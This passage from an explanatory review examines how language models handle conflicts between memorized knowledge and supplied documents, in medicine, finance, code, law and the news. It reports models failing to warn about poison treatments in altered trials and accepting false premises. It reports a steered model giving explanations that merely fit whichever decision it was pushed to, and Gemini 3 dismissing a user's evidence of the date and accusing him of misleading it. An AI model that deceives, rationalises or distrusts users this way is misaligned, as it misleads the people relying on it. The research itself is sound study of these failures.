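In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) used evidence that should have been easier to reject. They took 203 questions about clinical trials and replaced the treatment, in both the question and the trial reports, with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an ordinary object such as a bowling ball, or a poison or illegal drug such as mustard gas or heroin. The nine models tested could answer that the outcome was higher, lower, no different or uncertain.

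The models answered much the same way for the altered reports as for the real treatments, and a prompt urging scepticism made little difference. On average, each model chose "uncertain" less than 13 percentage points more often for the replacements than for the originals. For the toxic substances, up to 80% of the written reasoning showed no sign that anything was wrong. Sometimes a model explained the evidence in a way that made it plausible. For example, one suggested that a "SIM card" might be a flat, possibly absorbable material. HuatuoGPT-o1-7B, a medical model, was no better at spotting the problem than the general models.

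Most of the questions were about the outcome "given these studies", so a model that answered "higher" had read the trials correctly and hadn't necessarily endorsed heroin as a treatment. Its failure was giving no warning. Mo and colleagues leave open when safety should take priority over faithfulness to the evidence.

They also tracked the word "toaster" inside Qwen2.5-7B. After about six mentions in the altered trials, a classifier trained to tell treatments from objects classified it as a treatment. Mo and colleagues describe this as a loss of the model's knowledge about toasters. The change could equally come from using context normally, since anyone reading a report of a "toaster" trial would soon treat the word as the name of a therapy.

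#### False beliefs in the question

A question can also assume something false. *Cancer-Myth* (2025) tested leading models on cancer patients' questions that contained false assumptions, and none of the models corrected them more than 30% of the time. The wording of the question matters too. In *Diagnosing our datasets* (2025), all the models denied that there was evidence of microchips in vaccines, but two older ones, Alpaca and Flan T5, gave technical-sounding explanations when asked how vaccines contain them. The same paper found that models seemed more likely to repeat a debunked health claim when more of the relevant training documents supported it, so falling back on memory does not guarantee a safe answer.

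### What a patient or clinician might notice

Outdated advice can look well supported. A doctor who checked Mistral's citation would find a real review that backs the probiotics, and would discover the problem only by looking for a later version. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a similar example from bladder cancer. A 2024 European guideline advised doctors to consider the drug sacituzumab govitecan, but the updated guideline no longer lists it as a recommended option. A model could still cite evidence for the drug that met the earlier standard, which makes the error harder to spot.

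An incomplete update is hard to spot from the answer alone. The answer may name the right drug but omit the age limit or the condition for using it, so the clinician has to compare the answer with the guideline's wording. Small numerical errors, such as the inflated olanzapine dose that GPT-4o accepted in Wu and colleagues' test, are also easy to miss.

Sometimes the missing information is about the patient. *Position* (2026) describes a case in which OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, followed a guideline and recommended raising a patient's dose of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid, when the dose should have been lowered. The tool had missed a prescribing cascade, in which one drug is given to treat a side effect of another. A doctor or pharmacist who reviewed the full list of medicines might have caught it.

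Patients who use a chatbot at home have no such check. They may paste in a false claim from a website, receive advice based on it and start treating themselves with supplements or leftover prescription drugs. They also wouldn't see the order in which a search system supplied its pages. A clinician who suspects that a document has swayed an answer can ask again without it, or with the pages in reverse order. If the advice changes, the clinician needs to read the evidence in full.

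### How often chatbots give unsafe answers

For *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions* (2025), Draelos, Afreen and colleagues put 222 primary care questions to four public chatbots in late 2024. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer rated all 888 answers. They found problems in 21.6% of Claude's answers, 27.5% of Gemini's, 31.5% of GPT-4o's and 43.2% of Llama's. The share they judged unsafe ranged from 5.0% for Claude to 13.5% for GPT-4o.

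One unsafe answer suggested water or diluted juice for a constipated baby, although water can be fatal to young infants. Another, about breastfeeding with herpes, suggested bottle-feeding milk from the affected breast, which could infect the baby.

Only one physician rated each question, and the study didn't include doctors' answers for comparison. The chatbots are now two years old. Their rates don't measure how much harm memory caused, because the chatbots received no documents and the ratings count outdated facts together with other false or harmful content. The most common problem was that the chatbot hadn't asked for information it needed, such as the child's age.

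## How does memory tilt investment advice and forecasts?

Nobody can grade investment advice on the day it is given, because the right answer depends on later prices, but a model's memory can still distort the advice. The model may have learned from years of financial news to favour buying certain shares, and may recommend them regardless of what the documents it is given contain. When a model is tested on forecasting a quarter that its training data covers, it may recall what happened instead of predicting it.

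### Equal arguments for buying and selling

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models for such leanings by giving them evidence that should cancel out. They chose 427 large US companies that had been in the S&P 500 index for five years, so the models had probably read a lot about them. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was not one of the six, invented arguments for buying and for selling each company's shares. One argument for buying Microsoft described a secret quantum computing service, and one for selling eBay described slowing sales abroad. In every argument, the claimed effect on the share price was exactly 5%.

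Each model read equal numbers of arguments on both sides, in random order, and had to answer "buy" or "sell". It could not answer "hold", the natural response to a tie. The researchers repeated this ten times per company and calculated a preference score:

score = |buys − sells| / 10

A model scores 0 if it splits its ten answers evenly between two choices and 1 if it makes the same choice all ten times. Average scores across the 11 market sectors ranged from 0.75 to 0.96 for Llama 4 Scout and from 0.63 to 0.84 for DeepSeek V3, while those for GPT-4.1 and Mistral-24B stayed between 0.32 and 0.48. Most models also scored higher on the largest companies than on the smallest (0.86 against 0.67 for DeepSeek V3), and Lee and colleagues conclude that these models prefer large companies.

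The score can't support that conclusion, because it is an absolute value and doesn't show whether a model leaned toward buying or selling. A model that sold Apple ten times out of ten would score 1, as would one that bought it every time. The paper doesn't report which way the models leaned for any sector or size of company. It does show that they chose more consistently when the company was large. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because the models have read more about large companies, which is plausible, but a model that has read a lot about a company may consistently choose to sell it.

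A score above zero doesn't prove a leaning either. Tossing a coin ten times for each company would give an average score of about 0.25, because ten tosses seldom split evenly. GPT-4.1's scores are only modestly above that, whereas Llama's are far above it.

The differences between sectors are weaker evidence than the differences by size. For each model, the researchers compared the highest-scoring sector with the lowest. Eleven sectors make 55 pairs, and the widest of 55 gaps will often look significant by chance. After a standard correction for this, only Llama's sector gap might still be significant. The size gaps in DeepSeek V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B would still be significant after the same correction.

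The arguments themselves, rather than memory, could also explain this. The ten runs for each company drew on the same few arguments. If Gemini wrote a more convincing case against eBay than for it, a model with no training data about eBay might still sell every time.

Lee and colleagues found that all six models sided more often with contrarian arguments than with momentum arguments, and the difference was statistically significant in four. A momentum investor expects a price to keep moving in the same direction, while a contrarian expects it to reverse. The researchers used each style equally often to argue for buying and for selling. Here too, the wording may have contributed to the result. In the paper's example, the momentum argument for selling Apple is that the price has fallen below its recent average. The contrarian argument explains why that fall should reverse, so it also rebuts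 the momentum argument.

### When most of the evidence points the other way

The researchers then tested whether opposing arguments could change the models' decisions. For the group of companies with the highest preference score, they measured the flip rate, the share of runs in which a model reversed its usual decision. Nearly every decision flipped when they supplied only opposing arguments, but far fewer did when they added even one or two supporting arguments, although the opposing arguments were always in the majority.

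In the test of investment styles, the researchers kept the number of arguments on each side equal but made the opposing ones stronger, raising their stated effect from 5% to as much as 15%. Most models still changed their answer less than 60% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had shown almost no preference for either style, changed its answer most often.

Xie and colleagues had seen similar behaviour with mixed evidence on factual questions. It is less justified here, because the numbers in the prompt made the opposing side stronger. But a model that ignored the numbers would also have a low flip rate, and one that answered at random would flip half the time. To show that a leaning is responsible, researchers need to test how the model responds when equally lopsided evidence supports its favoured side.

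Park, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Your AI, On a Dial*, make that comparison for five open models. They varied the mix of arguments from four for selling to four for buying and fitted a curve to the models' decisions. The curve implies that Qwen3-8B followed a three-to-one majority about 96% of the time when it favoured buying, but only 64% when it favoured selling. So this model responds to evidence but is biased towards buying.

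A model's confidence may be a poor guide to how good the evidence is. In Lee and colleagues' test, DeepSeek V3 was very sure of its choice when the arguments were balanced and much less sure when most of them opposed its leaning.

Lee and colleagues caution that their method works poorly for reasoning models. Such a model can add up the stated percentages and pick the larger total, so the test measures its arithmetic rather than its bias. Real news rarely includes such percentages, so a model could pass this test and still be biased when it reads an annual report.

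### Hiding the company's name

A control in which the model reads the same arguments without the company's name would help to separate these explanations. If the model makes the same choice about an unnamed company, its memory of that company can't be the reason. Park and colleagues ran such a control, using a score that keeps the direction:

signed score = (buys − sells) / (buys + sells)

The table gives the totals for all 427 companies under balanced evidence. A score of +1 means the model always bought, and −1 means it always sold. In the "Told of its tendency" column, the prompt included a description of the model's known tendency and an instruction to weigh both sides even-handedly. The last column shows the result of adjusting a single neuron.

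| Model | Unchanged | Name hidden | Told of its tendency | Neuron adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +0.575 | +0.401 | +0.492 | −0.010 |
| Llama 4 Scout | +0.623 | +0.003 | −0.546 | −0.026 |
| DeepSeek-R1-14B | +0.095 | +0.026 | +0.673 | +0.010 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.000 | +0.291 | +0.856 | 0.000 |
| Mistral-24B | −0.029 | +0.650 | +1.000 | −0.029 |

Llama 4 Scout chose "buy" in 81% of its decisions when it saw the company names and in 50% when it didn't, so its preference for buying seems to depend on what it remembers about the companies. Qwen3-8B kept most of its preference without the names, which suggests a general tendency to buy. Gemma and Mistral favored buying only when the names were removed, perhaps because unfavorable associations with particular companies had been offsetting a similar tendency. But the prompt without names also included an instruction to use only the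 financial evidence, which may itself have affected the decisions.

Removing a company's name may not hide its identity, since an argument about deliveries of the 737 MAX still points to Boeing. Totals can also mislead, because a model's preferences for some companies can cancel out its preferences against others. This may be why Mistral's total was close to zero even though, in Lee and colleagues' test, its choices about individual companies were more consistent than chance. Comparing each company's score with and without its name would tell us more than these totals do.

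### Adjusting the bias through one neuron

Park and colleagues' main aim was to control a model's overall leaning. They searched the feed-forward layers for a neuron that could act as a dial:

1. They calculated how much a small change in each neuron would shift the model between "buy" and "sell", and shortlisted the most influential neurons.
2. Using half of the companies, they added a fixed number to a shortlisted neuron's activation at every token, and found which number produced each target score.
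3. They applied those numbers to the other half of the companies and kept the neuron that came closest to the targets.

In Qwen3-8B, the best neuron was number 4,099 in layer 23. Subtracting 11.44 from its activation made the model neutral overall and changed 29.6% of its decisions. In four of the five models, adjusting the chosen neuron could move the score nearly all the way from constant selling to constant buying. The side effects were small. The largest drop on seven tests of general and financial ability was 1.6 percentage points, and no drop was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Telling the models about their tendency was far less reliable. Mistral, which had been balanced, bought every time after being told.

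The models' explanations changed with their decisions. Given the same arguments about Boeing, the unmodified Qwen3-8B recommended buying and stressed the company's defence contracts and more efficient production. After the adjustment it recommended selling and stressed weaker cash flow. Either explanation would look reasonable to a client who saw only one.

A leaning can also affect which evidence a model finds. In another test, Qwen3-8B wrote its own search queries about companies' earnings calls, chose passages to open and wrote a short memo. Adjusting the neuron increased the emphasis on bad news by 88% in the queries, 41% in the opened passages and 74% in the memo. To make the model neutral in this task, the researchers had to subtract 34.42 instead of 11.44, so a setting that works for one task may not work for another.

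Adjusting neurons in this way changes the model's overall tendency to buy or sell but leaves any preference for particular companies or sectors in place. It also doesn't show where that tendency is stored, because adjusting a neuron can change a decision even if that neuron didn't cause the original one. The method requires access to the model's internal activations, which customers of commercial models don't have.

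### "Forecasting" the past

Investors usually test a strategy by running it on past data, a method called backtesting. If the strategy relies on a language model whose training data covers the test period, the model may have memorized the outcomes it is asked to predict. Economists call the resulting error look-ahead bias.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025), in *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, illustrate lookahead bias with Kodak. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and the next day its shares rose by as much as 318%. The researchers gave Llama 3.3 70B only Kodak's name, its stock symbol and the date of the rise, and asked whether the price had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of 0.9999. If it had been given the loan announcement and had predicted a rise, nobody could have told whether the prediction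 came from the news or from memory of the result.

Gao and colleagues asked a language model the same question about many companies and dates, without giving it any other information, and let it answer "up", "down" or "unknown". They measured recall as the combined probability of "up" and "down". Recall was well above zero for the years covered by training and fell almost to zero just after the model's cutoff in December 2023. They then had the model predict the next day's price movement from headlines. Its predictions were better where recall was stronger, and a one-standard-deviation increase in recall strengthened the link between prediction and actual return by about 32%.

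The link between recall and successful predictions disappeared for 2024, after the training cutoff. Recall therefore seems a better explanation for the link than the possibility that famous companies are easier to predict for other reasons. However, one year is a short period in which to detect a small effect.

#### How much market data a model remembers

In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked GPT-4o for economic figures from specific dates. For the years 1990 to 2023, its answers for the US unemployment rate were off by an average of 0.03 percentage points. Its answers for share prices were more accurate for large companies than for small ones. In the decade before its training cutoff, its average error was 3.2% for the largest fifth of companies and 15.2% for the smallest fifth.

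GPT-4o's average error for the daily level of the S&P 500 was 0.61% before its training cutoff and 16.9% after it. That contrast exaggerates the effect of memory, because anyone without recent news would guess a rising index badly a year later. When the researchers supplied the index for the previous two days, the errors were almost equal, at 0.50% before the cutoff and 0.64% after it. Predicting whether the index will rise or fall that day is a fairer test. With the same two days supplied, GPT-4o was right 80.8% of the time before the cutoff and 54.4% after it, little better than chance.

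#### Telling the model to forget

Researchers often instruct a model to ignore everything after a certain date. Lopez-Lira and colleagues told GPT-4o to use no information from after 2010, then asked whether US economic growth had exceeded 2.5% in given quarters. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to 2010 and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction appeared to have no effect.

That result held only when the instruction was in the system prompt alone. When the researchers repeated it in the user's message, the model declined to answer for 38 of the 51 later quarters and got 69% of the others right. The model seemed to follow the instruction more closely, but its accuracy still doesn't measure forecasting skill, because a model that has memorized the figures may be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know them. Lopez-Lira and colleagues argue that no accuracy score from the training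 period, high or low, can show how well the model would have forecast without that knowledge.

Eliseev and Seleznev (2026), in *Fake Date Tests*, use another method to check whether models obey instructions to ignore later knowledge. One prompt forbids any knowledge from after May 2002, gives "today" as 15 May 2005, supplies three current statistics and asks for the US interest rate a year later. Kimi K2 reasoned from the Federal Reserve's habits in the 1990s and answered 5.0%, the actual rate in May 2006. The researchers then keep the statistics and the 2002 limit but move "today" to a date long after the model's release. A model that obeys the limit should give much the same forecasts for both dates, but none of the tested models did.

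Failing this test may indicate recall but does not prove it. A careful forecaster with no knowledge of events after 2002 might reasonably trust patterns from the 1990s less for the distant future than for 2005.

#### Removing names and dates

Another common precaution is to remove names, dates and figures from the text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues anonymised earnings calls this way, but GPT-4o still identified the company in every call from Apple, Meta and Microsoft, and in 31% of calls from small companies. It identified companies much less often from single headlines. For the largest companies, it named the right one 7.5% of the time, five times better than random guessing but hardly better than always naming the company with the most headlines (7.0%).

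### How recall inflates a trading test

If a share rises or falls by 1% every day, a model with no forecasting skill guesses the direction correctly on 50 days out of 100, so its average gain is zero. If the model remembers what happened on 20 of those days and guesses on the other 80, it is right on 20 + 40 = 60 days.

average daily gain = (60 − 40) / 100 × 1% = 0.2%

Over a year of 250 trading days, that compounds to about 65% before costs. If an instruction to forget suppressed half of the recall, the model would still be right on 55 days in 100 and earn about 28% a year. It would earn nothing in live trading, because nobody has yet written about the days it would have to predict.

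Real forecasts have shown a drop of this kind. In *ChatMacro*, Alam, Boyle and colleagues (2026) found that ChatGPT's forecasts of US inflation were comparable to standard benchmarks in simulated tests on past data, but largely inaccurate and out of date when collected in real time. Recall of the inflation figures may not be the only reason. Eliseev and Seleznev point out that a model asked about a past month also remembers the policy debates and news of the time, but has no such information about a month after its training cutoff.

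However, recalling the past doesn't always improve a model's trading. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved during 20-day periods in 2022. Its answers had a correlation of 0.69 with the real movements, compared with 0.25 for periods after its training cutoff. But when the model had to forecast such movements from market data, showing it the companies' names did not improve its forecasts.

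Wang also compared 43 pairs of simulated trading runs, one in each pair with real names and dates and one without. Models that saw them earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but they mainly held portfolios that moved more closely with the market, and there was no sign they picked better shares. Recall may matter more in Gao and colleagues' test because a single dramatic day, such as Kodak's, leaves a clearer trace in the news than a 20-day movement.

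The safest test uses only data from after the model's training cutoff, but there is often too little of it. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It*, a 2026 paper on backtesting, reports that long tests are misleading because they include earlier data, while short ones are statistically unreliable. Luck is a large part of the problem. In Wang's experiment, two runs of the same model ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, though only their random starting points differed.

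### A client with a different aim

Lee and colleagues warn that a firm may want to invest in energy while its model steers clients towards technology. None of their prompts stated a client's aim, so they didn't test this. There is some evidence that models follow an aim when it is stated as a precise rule. Wang instructed GPT-5.6 Luna to keep at least 30% of its money in cash when markets were uncertain or falling. The share it held in stocks fell in all six comparisons, by an average of 30.3 percentage points.

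A general request for caution may lose its effect in a long prompt. Park and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to take a pessimistic view, then lengthened the prompt from about 550 to 16,000 tokens by adding earnings calls from unrelated companies. The instruction had less effect as the prompt grew. A client's file could easily be as long, with a single sentence near the top about avoiding losses.

Suppose a client needs the money for a house in two years and wants no more than 30% of it in shares. *MemTrial* (Wu, Cai and Wang, 2026) describes a system in which separate software adjusts every portfolio the model proposes, keeping risky assets below a cap and safer ones above a minimum, so the adviser doesn't have to rely on the model to respect the client's limit.

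Such limits don't determine which shares make up the 30%, or how thoroughly the model searched for bad news about them. To check the choice of shares and the search, the adviser can ask again with the companies' names removed, and then with the aim changed to saving for a retirement 30 years away. If the advice stays the same when the aim changes, the model is probably not using the aim, even if its explanation mentions it. An adviser who is shown a model's past returns should also ask for its knowledge cutoff and the results of several runs on data from after that date.

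## What happens when the world has changed since training?

A model asked to forecast a quarter that its training data covers has information that a real forecaster would lack. In most other work, the model has too little information, because its training data stops at the cutoff while prices, laws and office-holders keep changing. An answer from memory may have been right when the developers collected the training text but wrong by the time someone asks.

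### Why a model can't easily spot an outdated fact

The weights don't reliably record a date for each fact. A web page from 2015 and another from 2023 may name different directors for the same museum, and often neither sentence shows its date. Training makes the model more likely to produce both names, especially the one that appears more often, which is usually the older one, as in the example of Argentina's and Spain's football titles.

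If the change came after the cutoff, the model has no trace of it at all. It could still estimate the risk. Suppose that facts of a certain type last L years on average and change at a steady rate. The chance that a remembered one is wrong t years after the cutoff is then

P(out of date) = 1 − e^(−t/L)

If museums keep the same opening hours for three years on average, about 49% of the hours a model remembers will be wrong two years after its training cutoff. A remembered birthplace doesn't become outdated, because birthplaces never change. A model should therefore accept a new notice about opening hours more readily than a document that gives a different birthplace for someone.

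But the estimate requires today's date, which the model can get only from its context. If it uses the date its training text ended instead, t is zero and every memory looks current.

### Changing facts and unchanging ones

*DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that three small models did the opposite of what they should do according to this calculation. The researchers sorted questions by how often people had edited the answer in Wikidata, treating 2,500 answers with no edits as unchanging and 2,495 with more than one edit as changing. Each model answered every question with no document, with a real Wikipedia passage, and with the same passage with the answer swapped for a similar one.

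In the table, "adopted" means the model switched to the passage's answer after giving a different one without the passage. "Kept" means it repeated its original answer even though the passage contradicted it.

| Model (7 billion weights) | Unchanging facts: adopted | Changing facts: adopted | Unchanging facts: kept | Changing facts: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 78.4% | 61.0% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
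| Mistral | 70.5% | 51.6% | 5.4% | 7.0% |
| Qwen2 | 61.5% | 44.8% | 6.9% | 7.5% |

The models adopted the passage's answer 17 to 19 percentage points less often for facts that change over time than for unchanging facts. Users need the opposite, because they supply documents mainly when something may have changed, and a passage that contradicts an unchanging fact is more likely to contain a mistake. Augenstein, whose group ran the study, calls the result counter-intuitive.

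However, the models' tendency to keep their own answers explains only a little of the gap, because they did so just 0.6 to 3.2 points more often on changing facts. Most of the gap must come from other cases, chiefly those in which the model gave an answer that matched neither its original one nor the passage. Passages about changing facts may simply be harder to read, since an article about a footballer can name five clubs. The models had also memorized few of the facts to begin with, and answered only 7% to 13% correctly without a passage.

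Marjanović and colleagues suggest that a changing fact leaves several rival answers in the weights, which makes it harder to get the model to adopt any one answer from a passage in the prompt. In support, they found that models gave the passage's answer a lower probability before seeing the passage when the fact was a changing one. Their other evidence is mixed. If rival answers compete, a model asked the same question repeatedly should vary its answers more on changing facts, but Llama-2's answers varied slightly less on those than on unchanging facts.

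Counting edits is also an imperfect way to find changing facts, because an edit can correct a mistake as well as record a change. Some of the "changing" facts were probably stable. The researchers expect a weaker effect in larger models. Some evidence from real documents also points in the other direction. Augenstein reports that models checking a claim made more use of evidence published after the claim.

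### Software functions that no longer exist

Programmers build on libraries, collections of ready-made functions that other people maintain. The maintainers rename functions, remove them or change their inputs, but years of code written the old way stay on the web. A "deprecated" function still works, but the maintainers advise against using it, often because they plan to remove it. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (2024) tested how often models use deprecated functions when they complete code, and found rates of 25% to 38% across eight Python libraries. Cleaning old code out of the training data is impractical, because each new deprecation would require rebuilding the data and retraining the model.

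The obvious alternative is to give the model current documentation. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (Ashik, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 270 changes to Python libraries made after December 2023, using 11 models whose training data very probably ended earlier. Each model had to write a short working example of the new or changed function. Every prompt described the change, and in one condition it also included the function's full documentation. A second model judged whether the code used the update, and the researchers then ran the code that did.

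| Supplied to the model | Code used the update | Of that code, ran successfully |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the change | 74.6% | 42.6% |
| Description and documentation | 92.9% | 66.4% |

Multiplying the two columns gives the approximate share of all answers that both used the update and ran. That share rose from 32% to 62%. Every condition gave the models some notice of the change, so the study can't show how they would have done from memory alone.

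Documentation helped least when a function kept its name but took different inputs. GPT-4o mini, the best overall of the models tested, adopted these changes slightly more often with the documentation, but the share of that code that ran fell from 77.7% to 70.2%. For CodeLlama-13B, the share fell from 41.9% to 14.3%.

Ashik and colleagues conclude that models keep using outdated patterns even when they have the new specification. Their error counts suggest that this is a small part of the problem. With the best prompts, which also asked the models to reason first and check their work, 195 of the 2,970 answers ignored the update. Of these, 32 used only the old function and 24 mixed old and new, together about 2% of all answers. Another 82 left the update out, and outdated patterns may explain some of those too. In one of them, GPT-4o mini was supposed to use NumPy's new function `unique_values`,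 but it called the older `unique` and used the new name as a label for the result.

A further 781 answers used the update but failed to run. Nearly half of those failures were unrelated to the update, and another quarter came from wrong inputs, which a model may have remembered from the old version or made up.

All these models are at least a year and a half old. A coding agent that runs its own code will also get error messages for many of these failures, though a deprecated function is easier to miss because it still runs.

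### Amended laws

Before 1 January 2025, a German tenant's objection to a landlord's termination notice needed a handwritten signature. Since then, an email has been enough. If a tenant objects by email to a notice given on 10 February 2025, a model that remembers the old rule will tell the tenant that this valid objection is void.

*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) contains 115 questions like this about amendments that came into force after November 2024, and 113 that must be answered using an older law. In one of the 113, a police officer orders a blood sample from a drunk driver in March 2017 without asking the judge on duty. That was unlawful then, but a change in August 2017 made it lawful. A language model drafted the questions, and two law students and a lawyer rejected more than half of the drafts.

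The table shows how often each model reached the right legal outcome. For the last column, software read the date of the events from the question and gave the model only the provisions in force on that date.

| Law needed and model | Memory only | Web search | Statutes filtered by date |
|---|---|---|---|
| New law, ChatGPT-5.1 | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| New law, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5% |
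| Old law, ChatGPT-5.2 | 49.6% | 46.9% | 72.6% |
| Old law, Claude Opus 4.5 | 35.4% | 63.7% | 81.4% |
| Old law, DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 39.8% | 44.2% |

The scores in the first column make the models look better than they are, because many questions have a yes-or-no answer that a model can get right by chance. ChatGPT-5.1 got 40% of the outcomes right from memory, but none of its answers had fully correct reasoning. It also never declined to answer, although the prompt told it to decline if it lacked the information. Claude Sonnet 3.7 declined 22 times.

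With the filtered statutes, ChatGPT-5.1 applied the right version of the law in 73.0% of its answers but identified all the right provisions in only 47.8%. Finding the relevant provisions was harder than applying the right version, so the errors that remain in the last column aren't obviously due to memory.

#### When the newest text is the wrong one

Web search didn't reliably fix the problem, and ChatGPT-5.2 did no better with it than from memory on questions about old law. With search, the models scored 0.20 to 0.24 points higher (on a 0-to-1 scale) on events after October 2014 than on earlier ones, a gap that didn't appear with the filtered statutes. Prior and colleagues suggest that search engines favour recent pages and so return the current version of a law even for an old case. Always trusting the most recent source would also fail on old cases.

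A model that has the right amendment may still not know the current law. Amending acts often consist of instructions to replace certain words in an existing section, so the reader has to work out the resulting text. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites a test in which models produced exactly the right text for 50% of single amendments and 21% of chains of amendments.

#### Old amendments and overruled cases

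A model can also give the old rule when the law changed long before its training cutoff. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested three chatbots on 60 contract law cases. They scored between 80% and 100% on established doctrine. On ten cases that depended on India's 2018 amendment of its Specific Relief Act and on later developments, ChatGPT scored 70%, Perplexity 60% and Meta AI 50%. The larger volume of text about the old law could explain the lower scores, but each of the ten cases counts for ten percentage points, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't establish the cause.

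Courts change the law too, by overruling their earlier decisions. *Do LLMs Truly Understand When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (2025) tested models on US Supreme Court cases and concluded that they relied on simple date logic (for example, that an earlier case can't overrule a later one) more than on the legal arguments.

These errors can be harder to catch than the invented citations that have embarrassed lawyers in court. A search of a legal database will expose an invented case, but a lawyer who looks up an outdated provision may find the old wording on an old page and take it as confirmation. To catch the error, the lawyer has to check which version applied on the day of the events, much as a doctor has to check whether a later guideline has replaced the one a model cites.

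### Chatbots that deny the news

On 3 January 2026 the United States captured Nicolás Maduro, the president of Venezuela. When the magazine *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture some hours later, ChatGPT replied that it hadn't happened. Perplexity also denied it and suggested that the user had seen misinformation. *Wired* blamed the models' knowledge cutoffs. The cutoff for that version of ChatGPT was September 2024.

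CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes that explanation. Its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, and this time it searched the web and answered correctly. They infer that it hadn't searched the first time, which is probably right, though by the 5th there was also much more coverage to find. Searching is slow and expensive, so chatbots don't do it for every question, and automatic routing determines when they do. Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as likely fraud, which CJR takes to mean that the system gave it fewer resources.

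If ChatGPT did not run a search, it had no news report to override. Its memory conflicted only with the assumption in the user's question that the capture had happened.

In a 2025 study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from public broadcasters assessed more than 3,000 answers from four assistants. RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, reports that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each named Francis as the pope after his death and the election of Leo XIV, but doesn't mention whether the assistants had searched the web. According to EBU (2025), 20% of the answers had major accuracy problems, but that figure counts outdated information and invented details together.

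#### When doubt is reasonable

Some doubt is reasonable when a user tells a model that a president has been captured, because people test chatbots with made-up news. Real web pages can also mislead. In the same broadcasters' study, Gemini repeated a joke about Elon Musk from a satirical column as if it were fact.

Doubt doesn't justify a denial, however. If the capture had happened in 2023, thousands of training documents would have mentioned it, so a model that remembered none of them could fairly conclude that the story was false. But if the story describes an event after the cutoff, the model would remember nothing whether it was true or false, so by Bayes' rule its lack of memory shouldn't change the odds. The model should search, or tell the user that the event may be too recent for it to know about.

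### "It is still 2024"

Doubting a date because it falls after the training cutoff is harder to defend. Developers release a model months after its training data ends, and people use it for a year or more, so the model should treat a date after the cutoff as normal.

In November 2025 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy got access to Google's Gemini 3 a day before its release and told it that the year was 2025. The model insisted that it was 2024. According to The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion*, it dismissed his attempts to prove the date and suggested that he was trying to mislead it. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* adds that the model had no internet connection at that point. The model's memory of its training data outweighed the evidence Karpathy supplied until it could search, when it accepted the date and apologised.

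The same model can behave differently in different products. On Google's developer forum, users complained in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* that the model gave the correct date in the Gemini app but not in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One person replied that the model can look up the date in the app with a search or another tool.

#### Treating the present as fiction

Developers can also state the date in the system prompt, as Google did for Gemini 3, but this doesn't always work. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated*, a blog post from the week of the release, describes a case in which a writer asked the model to edit a newsletter about recent events in AI. The system prompt gave the date as 18 November 2025. In its reasoning, the model treated that date as the future and the newsletter as fiction, so it had no reason to check the facts and decided to edit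 for flow and internal consistency.

Gemini 3 Pro sometimes doubted search results too. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present* collects examples from early 2026 in which the model had search turned on. Asked who leads the US Department of War, it correctly named Pete Hegseth. But in its reasoning it had called the news pages it found a sign of "alternate reality or satire", because they were from 2026 and mentioned a second Trump term. The post reports that the model nearly always reached a reasonable answer after a lot of wasted effort. In these cases the answer followed the search results, and a user who read only the answer would have seen nothing odd.

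One reader of the post wondered whether the suspicion was a side effect of training the model to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document. Such attacks often rely on making a model believe strange things about its situation. Nobody has tested this explanation.

A system prompt could include more than the current date. If it also states the training cutoff, the model can calculate how much time has passed, and a short list of major events since the cutoff would make later news less surprising. Another reader suggested addressing the problem in training, by teaching models that their knowledge will eventually be months out of date and that search results will then contain surprising news.

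## What makes models use their sources better, and at what cost?

Developers can change how a model uses its documents by rewriting the prompt, changing how the model picks each word, training it further or redesigning the system around it. To judge any of these remedies, they need to measure how often the model follows a correct document and how often it follows an incorrect one. The model's judgement improves only if the gap between these two rates widens. *CUB* (2025), a benchmark for such remedies, therefore tests each one on correct, conflicting and irrelevant contexts.

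Some remedies improve one figure and worsen the other. If a remedy costs L points of accuracy with right documents and gains G points with wrong ones, it pays off when the share of wrong documents is above

L / (L + G)

A remedy that loses 2 points and gains 18, for example, is worth having if more than 10% of the documents are wrong.

### Prompts

Asking a model to check its sources can make both figures worse. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) paired questions about news events with invented passages, some containing the right answer and some a false one. The baseline prompt told the model to use both the passage and its own knowledge, and to give the answer it believed if they conflicted. A second prompt told it to verify that the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from the passage or abstain. The table shows the results for events that happened before the models'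 knowledge cutoffs.

| Model | False passage adopted: baseline | False passage adopted: "verify" | Correct with true passage: baseline | Correct with true passage: "verify" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 42.7% | 74.8% | 92.3% | 62.5% |
| o4-mini | 33.9% | 87.0% | 85.8% | 64.2% |
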